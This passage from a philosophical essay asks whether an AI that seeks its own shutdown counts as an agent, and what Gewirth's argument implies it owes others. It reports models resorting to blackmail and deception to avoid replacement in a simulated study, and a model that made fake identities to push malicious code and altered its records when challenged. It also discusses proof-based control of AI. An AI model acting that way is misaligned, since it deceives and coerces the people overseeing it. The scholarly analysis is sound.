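Gewirth also requires agents to act voluntarily for purposes they regard as good. A shutdown-seeking system has a purpose of this kind. Its installed wish differs from a compulsion, which might make its actions involuntary. Someone with a compulsion to check the front door keeps checking even when this makes her miss a train she badly wants to catch. The machine leaves its button alone for as long as waiting improves its chances of being shut down, and it has no other aim for the wish to override. A shutdown-indifferent agent may choose at random between a short life and a long one, but this doesn't make its work involuntary, just as a diner who tosses a coin between two dishes she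 can't rank still orders voluntarily.

If regarding something as good requires consciousness, we don't know whether any machine can do it. List keeps consciousness separate from agency, and others think bacteria are agents without being conscious. Requiring consciousness for agency would exclude every unconscious machine, whatever its goal, but would not exclude a conscious machine that wanted to be off.

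The most demanding account requires an agent to reflect on its motives and endorse or reject them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) call this autonomous agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that autonomy requires desires about one's desires. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be rid of the craving.

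In one sense, a shutdown-seeking agent could meet this condition too easily. As Goldstein and Robinson point out, it would be less likely to shut down without its goal, so it has reason to want to keep that goal. But an AI that cared only about paperclips could approve of its own goal in the same way, so this kind of approval does little to test a goal. A proper test requires an independent standard. The standard could be another final goal, but then the agent would not be shutdown-seeking in the strict sense. It could also be a rule for assessing goals, such as rejecting any that are inconsistent or rest on false beliefs, and the goal of being off could pass that test.

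A strictly shutdown-seeking agent can reflect in a limited way, and whether that is enough to make it an agent depends on what reflection has to include. A shutdown-indifferent agent could meet the requirement more easily, because it could conclude that its work matters but the time it spends on it doesn't. Nobody has shown that an existing model reflects in this way.

### A goal that other people installed

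*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems lack meaningful agency because their intentions come from outside. Formosa and colleagues make a fuller case. They think agency begins with organisms such as bacteria, which constantly adjust to their surroundings to survive. In their view, current AI lacks even this basic agency because it works within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", does not learn from events as they happen, and has no body through which to engage with an environment. They say it also lacks full autonomy, because it cannot examine and revise the values that training gave it.

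Chai and Railton think it is increasingly out of date to say that algorithms can only produce what people put into them. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and improved as its developers removed human input. Newer methods also let AI agents adapt their reasoning while they work.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a more worrying example from a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. People had given the model its goal, but it worked out these steps itself.

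The bacterium is also a poor contrast with the machine. Natural selection shaped it to pursue survival, and it did not choose this goal any more than a machine chooses its objective. If an agent's goals must originate with the agent, the bacterium is not an agent either. Formosa and colleagues could reply that survival is the bacterium's own goal because the bacterium benefits from it, whereas a machine's objective serves its designers. But they would then be excluding the machine because its goal does not serve its own survival, and whether an agent's goals must do that is the question in dispute.

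They also compare current AI to people whose values come from oppressive socialisation, which counts against their conclusion. Someone whose parents taught her always to defer to men may be less autonomous than other people, but she makes plans, works and bargains, and is clearly an agent.

We also don't usually ask where people's goals came from before we treat them as agents. List points out that a judge deciding whether a defendant acted freely asks whether he was sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion, not whether he controlled everything that formed his character. List also counts well-organised companies as agents, although their founders set their purposes. Some companies exist only to build one stadium and then dissolve.

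If having an installed goal disqualified a system from being an agent, it would rule out an AI that makes coffee as well as one that seeks shutdown. It would not rule out Joan, Regan's example of a person who wants to be dead, unless someone else had given her that wish. A constitutivist who relied on this criterion would therefore still have to explain why Joan must value her continued agency.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* adds that AI systems behave deterministically except where developers have built in randomness. This could be a problem for a shutdown-indifferent agent whose training rewarded it for choosing at random how long to run. List replies that a system can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and still have several options open to it at the level where we explain its behaviour by beliefs and goals. He says the same of human beings and their brains.

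Giving a system a goal might still wrong it. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AIs came to have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen defends designing robots that want to serve people in *The ethics of robot servitude*. They disagree about whether designers may give a machine such wants, but both assume that a machine could have them.

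### A goal the system cannot revise or endorse

A system may seem less like an agent if it cannot change its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses Wolfhart Totschnig's view that a fully autonomous agent can change its goals, guided by its values. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) allows an agent's goals to come from other people but requires those goals to adapt to the environment, which seems to rule out a fixed goal.

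The philosopher Elijah Millgram has imagined creatures, called "Piltdown Men", that could not meet such a requirement. According to Walden's *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (2018), they are born, identify their environment, load a program that suits it and run that program until they die. They fish if they live by the sea and herd yaks if they live in the mountains. Millgram thinks human beings are different because we can abandon one way of life and train ourselves for another.

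A shutdown-seeking machine with a fixed goal only looks like an agent, but the same is true of a machine that can only ever want paperclips. Joan, who wants to die, is an agent because people who want to die can change their minds and often do. By the same reasoning, a shutdown-seeking machine that could revise its goal would be an agent, even if it had not done so.

Being unable to revise a goal may not matter so much anyway. A father who could not stop caring about his children would still be an agent. List discusses Martin Luther, who allegedly said of his criticism of the Church that he could "do no other". Luther was an agent on both Daniel Dennett's view and List's. Dennett thought that Luther acted freely even if he literally could not have done otherwise. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

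Another objection is that the machine could not endorse its goal if it did reflect. It would then be like a smoker who hates her craving, but she is still an agent when she goes out to buy cigarettes. The constitutivist also needs to explain why reflection would turn the machine against being off. If the explanation is that every agent who reflects sees the value of its own agency, the constitutivist is using the disputed claim to dismiss a counterexample to it.

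Being off may be a pointless goal, but if that ruled out agency, a machine whose goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay would not be an agent either. Some people with a terminal illness reflect long and carefully and still want to die. English law does not treat people as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. Similarly, we should not conclude that someone is incapable of reflection just because we dislike what she decided.

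### Parts that do not serve persistence

Enactivists ground agency in the biological organisation of living things. Fourie summarises their three conditions for agency. First, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, so that its boundary does not depend on an observer. Second, what is good or bad for it must depend on what it needs to stay in existence. Third, it must actively regulate its exchanges with its environment rather than merely take part in them. A bacterium meets these conditions, since it maintains its own membrane and moves towards food. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros have applied the conditions to large language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

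Enactivists have reasons for this view that are unrelated to shutdown, and they apply it consistently. It excludes the coffee machine, and it would exclude even an AI that resisted every attempt to turn it off, unless the AI also maintained itself as organisms do.

But the view helps constitutivists less than it seems to. Joan wants to be dead, but her body still digests food and fights off colds, so she meets the enactivist conditions for agency. Constitutivists could exclude her only by requiring that an agent's aims also serve its persistence, and then no one who wanted to die could act on that wish. Other animals' behaviour does not always serve their own survival either. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards, but swimming upriver is surely something they do as agents.

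Korsgaard thinks that living things have a self-maintaining form, but her general account of standards does not require one. Pauer-Studer (2017) explains in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that the standards for a thing come from how its parts work together to serve its purpose. A dissolvable stitch, for example, is not meant to last.

### When exclusion is principled

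A strict account of agency is acceptable if the reasons for it do not depend on the disputed value and its defenders apply it to every system with the same feature. Requirements that agents be conscious, learn from experience or be able to revise their goals could pass this test. They would exclude many machines with ordinary goals, but they would not show that agents must value their continued agency, because a conscious system that learned and could revise its goals might still want to be shut down.

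Formosa and colleagues build more than this into basic agency. They write that an agent avoids states "that threaten its self-maintenance". If this is part of the definition, it is trivial that every agent tries to maintain itself. Their conditions for full autonomy include self-respect and regarding oneself as a bearer of dignity with the authority to set one's own ends. This is very close to the worth reading. A constitutivist who adopted these definitions would get both the continuation reading and something like the worth reading without having to argue for them. (Formosa and colleagues are not defending constitutivism, so this is no objection to their using the definitions for other purposes.)

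Walden reports that critics such as Tiffany accuse constitutivists of switching between a very general kind of agency, which nobody can escape, and a narrower kind, from which they derive their norms. An account that required agents to maintain themselves would be open to this charge. A machine that plans and bargains its way to shutdown is still deciding what to do, so it is an agent in the general sense. But constitutivists would still need to explain why norms for self-maintaining agents should apply to it.

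Walden thinks the nature of agency will always be open to dispute, as the nature of art is. Artists keep making things that do not fit the existing idea of art, and their audiences accept some of them as art and reject others. People likewise invent new ways to live and depend on other people to recognise them. If Walden is right, a constitutivist may argue that a shutdown-seeking machine is not an agent, but cannot rule it out in advance by appealing to the nature of agency.

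Walden's view also weakens the counterexample, because it implies that the machine's status as an agent is open to dispute too. But an unresolved dispute is worse for constitutivists, since they need to show that their claim holds for every agent.

### Agents, but defective ones

Korsgaard thinks that people who act badly are still agents, but defective ones, just as a shabby house is still a house. On her view, good actions unify the person who performs them and bad actions do not, and unity comes in degrees. A constitutivist could similarly say that a shutdown-seeking machine is a defective agent because it fails to value what agents ought to value. The machine would then not be a counterexample to the claim that agents ought to value those things.

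It is hard to say what the defect is. Pauer-Studer objects to Korsgaard that people often plan bad actions very carefully and may be thoroughly unified while they do so. Similarly, the machine is probably more unified than most people, because it has one final goal and does everything else for the sake of it.

Pauer-Studer's own solution relies on a distinction between constitutive and regulative rules. Constitutive rules make a practice what it is, so anyone who rejects them is no longer taking part. Regulative rules guide participants, who can break one without leaving the practice. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways, her opponent will correct her and the game will go on, but if she keeps doing it, he will eventually conclude that she is no longer playing chess.

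Shutdown-seeking machines suggest that agency has no rule requiring agents to value their continued agency. Such a machine would break this rule consistently, because it values its continued agency only as a means to shutdown. If the rule existed, the machine would be like a chess player who keeps moving her pawn sideways, and we should expect it to stop counting as an agent. But the machine goes on planning and bargaining as well as ever, while the player's game falls apart.

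Taking the means to one's ends looks much more like a rule of agency. If the machine supposedly wanted to be off but never looked for the key, and ignored the button even when it was within reach and the machine gained nothing by waiting, we would soon doubt that it was acting for that purpose.

Pauer-Studer thinks that the categorical imperative is constitutive of the practice of morality, but that moral rules are not constitutive of agency as such. Someone who rejects the categorical imperative completely may therefore lose her identity as a moral agent, but she remains an agent. A constitutivist could likewise say that the shutdown-seeking machine is not a prudent agent. That may be true, but the constitutivist would still have to show that every agent must be prudent.

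One might also say that the machine would discover its mistake if it reflected further. Korsgaard gives a similar answer to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who described an ideal Mafioso living by a code of strength and honour. She accepts that the Mafioso's obligations are real but thinks that he would abandon the code if he reflected on the value of his own humanity. Pauer-Studer replies that the authority of a moral principle cannot depend on how much a particular Mafioso reflects. In the machine's case, we would also need an argument that being an agent commits it to valuing its future. Without one, we have no reason to expect further reflection to lead the machine to value its future, or to call the machine defective if it doesn't.

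### Models that act to avoid shutdown

Some existing models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. In a study published in June 2025, Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers harmless goals and access to tools in simulated companies. Some resorted to blackmail or deception when their goals were threatened or they were about to be replaced. The essay *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* reports blackmail rates of up to 96% in this study among models facing simulated shutdown. The models' behaviour depended partly on whether they thought the situation was real or a test.

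Several explanations of this do not assume that the models value survival for its own sake. Being replaced would have stopped them from reaching their goals, so staying in place may have been only a means. The essay instead proposes that they were completing a familiar pattern, partly shaped by science fiction. Boland (2025) sees early evidence of ethical reasoning in cases where models appear to disobey shutdown commands. That seems generous, but if it were right, the models would be resisting because of values other than survival.

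Even if a model valued its survival for its own sake, this would not show that agency requires doing so. Language models learn from text written by people, most of whom want to live, so it would not be surprising if some acquired the same wish. Training can also weaken the tendency, as it did in the models that Thornley and his colleagues trained to be neutral.

### Treating apparent agents as agents

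People may have to decide how to treat an AI before anyone can establish whether it is an agent. Beyleveld and the legal scholar Shaun Pattinson have developed a way to apply Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency under such uncertainty, and a proposal from 2026 extends it to AI. If we wrongly deny that something is an agent, we may violate its rights to freedom and well-being. The proposal therefore recommends treating an apparent agent as an agent, unless this would create a greater risk of harm to other agents.

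This would not give an AI the same protection as a person. The proposal ranks the goods at stake, with life and basic well-being among the most important, and accounts for how likely each harm is. When an AI's continued operation conflicts with human safety, people may contain it or shut it down if no milder measure would be enough.

The proposal treats the survival strategies of current models as evidence of "ostensible agency", meaning behaviour that is purposive and responds to context. But a machine that schemed to get itself shut down would be just as purposive, so anyone who looked only for attempts to survive would overlook it.

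Such a machine wants to be switched off, so switching it off would not interfere with its freedom, but making it work for access to its off button might. Users who followed the 2026 proposal as a precaution would therefore have to justify keeping it running.

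## Whether an agent that does not value its own agency must still respect others

Gewirth tried to show that agents must respect one another by arguing that every agent must value its own freedom and well-being. If a shutdown-seeking machine need not value its continued agency, it might seem free to disregard everyone else's too. Suppose such a machine has to translate contracts for ten more days before its users unlock its shutdown button. It discounts the future, so it would rather be off today. It shares a power supply with the computer that Tom, who is paralysed, uses to speak. The machine could switch itself off at once by overloading the supply, but this would also destroy Tom's computer without his consent and leave him unable to speak for months.

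Gewirth would say the machine contradicts itself if it goes ahead. Whether he is right depends on how an agent's claims about its own agency create duties to others.

### When each agent's willingness is the exception

In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant’s Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld gives a short derivation of these duties. The machine could go through it like this:

1. I ought to defend my generic conditions of agency unless I am willing to suffer damage to my ability to act.
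2. I must accept this simply because I am an agent.
3. Tom is an agent too, so he must accept the same statement about himself.
4. Whatever an agent must accept simply because it is an agent is a standard for all agents. So I must let the statement about Tom guide my actions, and he must let the statement about me guide his.

The machine is willing to lose its own agency, so it may give it up. But the exception in the statement about Tom depends on Tom's willingness, and he is not willing. Similarly, a woman who lets anyone walk through her garden does not gain the right to walk through her neighbour's. On this version, the machine has to leave Tom's computer alone and translate contracts for ten more days.

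Beyleveld's principle allows some damage to others against their will if it is not disproportionate, but this does not help the machine. Agents do not need to be off in order to act, so the delay does not damage the machine's agency, whereas Tom would lose his speech. The machine would be allowed to go ahead if Tom had a spare computer and gave his permission. It would also be allowed to switch off a second shutdown-seeking machine for good, but not to corrupt the memory that the second machine needed to earn its own shutdown. A shutdown-indifferent machine would have the same duties. It may not take Tom's computer apart to make paperclips, even if it does not mind being taken apart itself.

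The last step of the derivation is its weak point. Every goalkeeper has a duty to keep the ball out of her own net, but not out of her opponent's. Beyleveld answers that if I must accept a norm simply because I am an agent, I must also think that being an agent makes the norm valid, and so that it is just as valid for every other agent. This shows that the machine must agree that Tom ought to defend his computer. It is less clear that the machine must therefore spare the computer, since a striker can agree that the goalkeeper ought to defend her goal and still shoot at it.

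An agent that loved its life could raise the same objection, so this gap has nothing to do with shutdown. If Beyleveld's derivation works for ordinary agents, it also works for the machine, and he can concede that continued agency is optional without weakening that derivation.

### When duties depend on purposes

Regan grants, for the sake of argument, that Zeke must claim a right to worship Baal and concede the same right to everyone else. But he takes "the same right" literally. Zeke does not claim a right to worship whichever god he pleases, so he need not concede one, and a follower of Marduk gets only the freedom to worship Baal, which she doesn't want. Likewise, the machine claims what it needs to be shut down and concedes to Tom whatever he would need to bring about his own death. But Tom wants to talk to his daughter, and nothing the machine claims for itself commits it to protecting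 his freedom to do so.

Tom might get some protection from his computer by accident. If he ever wanted to die, he might have to ask for help, so the computer would have to leave him able to speak. But a right to what he needs in order to be dead would not protect him from being killed, so the computer would wrong Tom if it left him alive and unable to speak, but not if it killed him.

Gewirth would object that the machine would still claim its rights if it had a different goal, so it cannot hold that it has them only because it seeks shutdown. Regan would answer, as he does about purposes an agent may have later, that the machine can predict it would make that claim without endorsing it. Beyleveld would say that all agents need the generic conditions of agency, but a machine next to its shutdown button may have no use for speech.

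Regan thinks Gewirth can show that agents cannot limit rights to people like themselves. His example is Mary, an Irish-American who wants to climb Dhaulagiri, a mountain in Nepal. Her ethnicity has nothing to do with why she thinks the climb is good, so she can't deny other climbers the rights she claims just because they aren't Irish-American. But he concedes, for the sake of argument, that she would owe others nothing if her purpose were to climb the mountain *as an Irish-American*. He doubts that many people value their projects this way. A shutdown-seeking machine might, because its designers want it to care about its own shutdown and not anyone else's, so on this account it might not have to concede any rights to others.

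The duties could then be one-sided. Regan reads Gewirth as holding that each agent must respect others only because its own commitments require it. He offers this reading in reply to the philosopher James Sterba, who objected that claiming a right does not by itself give anyone else a reason to respect it. Gewirth expected every agent's commitments to lead to the same set of rights. If they do not, Tom's many projects might oblige him to respect the machine, even though the machine's single project gives it no duties to him.

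It doesn't follow that the machine may silence Tom. Regan, who is not a Kantian, thinks that some projects really are better than others. He says that if a pianist cannot explain why playing the piano is valuable without also explaining why the violin or botany is valuable, she should care about other people's freedom to pursue those things. He expects the correct account of what is good to commit agents to caring about others' freedom to pursue many kinds of projects. So he could say that the machine is badly wrong about what matters. He would deny only that it contradicts itself, which is what Gewirth set out to prove.

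### A proof as a safety measure

*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai 2014) proposes relying on Gewirth's argument to make advanced AI moral. Kornai takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be at least as rational and as capable of voluntary action as human beings. He hopes to bind such AIs to Gewirth's principle whatever their goals, just as no AI, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass.

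Kornai wants a proof because he thinks nothing else would be reliable enough. Natural mass extinctions happen about once every hundred million years, and he calculates that a processor at the limits of physics could carry out 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year. For an AI that could destroy humanity with a single error to be no more dangerous than nature, it would have to make at most one error in 10⁶⁴ operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about one part in 10¹², so he concludes that no physical barrier would suffice.

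He claims that AIs would be subject to Gewirth's argument "provided Gewirth's argument can be formally shown to be conclusive", and he proposes turning the argument into a proof that a computer can check. He thinks that an error-free argument would override Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand the argument, because it would apply whatever the AI's utility function.

Shutdown-seeking agents challenge that last claim. Kornai counts freedom and well-being among the instrumental goals that Bostrom describes, but a shutdown-seeking machine has no use for them once it is off. Beyleveld's version of the argument allows for this and would still apply to every agent. On Regan's version, what an agent owes others depends on what it wants, so anyone relying on the argument would have to know the AI's goals after all.

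A further problem is that a proof that the machine ought not to overload the power supply would not stop it from doing so, because overloading the power supply, unlike squaring the circle, is possible. Kornai knows that people live with contradictions and that an AI might refuse to be rational. He hopes to prove a further theorem, that any system of logic stronger than one that yields Gewirth's conclusion must also yield it. AIs that accepted that conclusion would then have an evolutionary advantage, and the more capable ones would restrain the rest.

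This might work on an AI that wanted to survive. But a shutdown-seeking machine doesn't mind being outcompeted, and other AIs would be rewarding it if they switched it off. To restrain it, they would have to keep it running and away from its button. Kornai also says that a system with a compulsion too strong to override is an instrument, and that its creator is responsible for what it does. If the machine's wish to be off were such a compulsion, its makers would be to blame for Tom's loss, but Gewirth's argument would not apply to the machine.

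### The premises of the verified proof

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, later checked a version of the argument using Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They first proved that every agent must accept that it has a right to freedom and well-being. In April 2019, they added a proof that every agent must accept that *all* agents have this right. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report that the software can verify the whole argument in under a second on an ordinary laptop. They call the work a first step towards assessing Kornai's proposal.

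The verification establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. Some of the premises come from the first stage of Gewirth's argument, including that whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for it, and that every agent needs freedom and well-being for any purpose. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that the proof also needed premises that he had left implicit:

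- Anything that is an agent is essentially an agent, and so counts as one from every agent's point of view.
- If something is good for an agent more or less by definition, and is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state can no longer come about.

The premises also include the assumption that an agent can have or lack freedom and well-being. The software confirmed that the premises are consistent by finding a model in which they are all true. That model contains only one individual, so there is nobody else for that individual to respect.

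*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the problems the software revealed in Gewirth's argument as minor. They may be minor to a logician, but several of the argument's premises matter a good deal for shutdown.

One difficulty is that needing something for a purpose can mean two things. It can mean that the purpose could not be achieved at all without that thing. In this sense, the machine does not need freedom and well-being, because a power cut would be enough to shut it down. It can also mean that the agent could not achieve the purpose itself without that thing. In this sense, the machine does need them, but well-being includes life, and Joan's case shows that an agent need not value being alive just because it must be alive to act. So one of Gewirth's premises is false of the machine in either sense. The software could not detect this, because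 it takes the premises as given.

The proof also leaves out time. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller base it on a logic that can represent who is speaking, where, when and in which possible world, but they keep only the speaker and the world. They say restoring the rest would be straightforward. It may be technically, but the premises would then have to specify how long an agent needs its freedom and well-being.

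To get from one agent to another, the argument relies heavily on the premise that whatever is by definition good for an agent ought to be the case. This premise moves from what is good for a particular agent to an obligation that is not relative to any agent. Keeping the ball out is good for a goalkeeper, but nobody concludes that the other team ought not to score. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller limit the premise to what is good by definition and call it the weakest one they could find. Still, someone who doubts that Tom's needs give the machine a reason to spare his computer will reject it.

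The definition of a right is also stricter than Beyleveld's. In the verified proof, an agent has a right to freedom and well-being if nobody ought to interfere with its having them, with no exception for an agent willing to lose them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain the definition as being about other individuals, but the formula covers everyone, including the agent itself. Taken literally, it means that the users would violate the machine's right by granting its wish to be switched off, and the machine would violate its own right by pressing the button. This is closer to Kant's ban on destroying oneself than to Beyleveld's principle.

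The verified conclusion protects Tom if destroying his computer counts as taking away his freedom and well-being. But the proof treats these as a single property that an agent either has or lacks, so it gives no way to compare months without speech with a ten-day delay. It also does not resolve Kornai's practical worry that an AI might fail to recognise human beings as agents. The premise that agents are essentially agents implies that if Tom is an agent from his own point of view, he is one from the machine's too, but it does not give the machine a way to tell that he is.

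Kornai wanted to derive Gewirth's principle without any additional axioms, and the verified proof does not do that. Adding time and an exception for willing agents would bring the proof closer to Beyleveld's version, but it would still need a premise that takes us from what is good for one agent to what others ought to do. Critics of Gewirth could continue to reject that premise without contradicting themselves.
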